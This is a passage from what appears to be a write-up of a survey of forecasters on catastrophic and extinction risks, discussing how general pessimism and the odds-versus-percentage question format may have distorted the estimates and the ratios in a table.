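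Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that general pessimism affected many answers. The ratios avoid some of this problem, because doubling every estimate leaves them unchanged. They can still be distorted by the way people handle very small numbers. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. The effect was probably much smaller for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but nobody has measured it for them. If the format shifts answers about extinction more than answers about catastrophe, a different one could have changed all the ratios in the first table.
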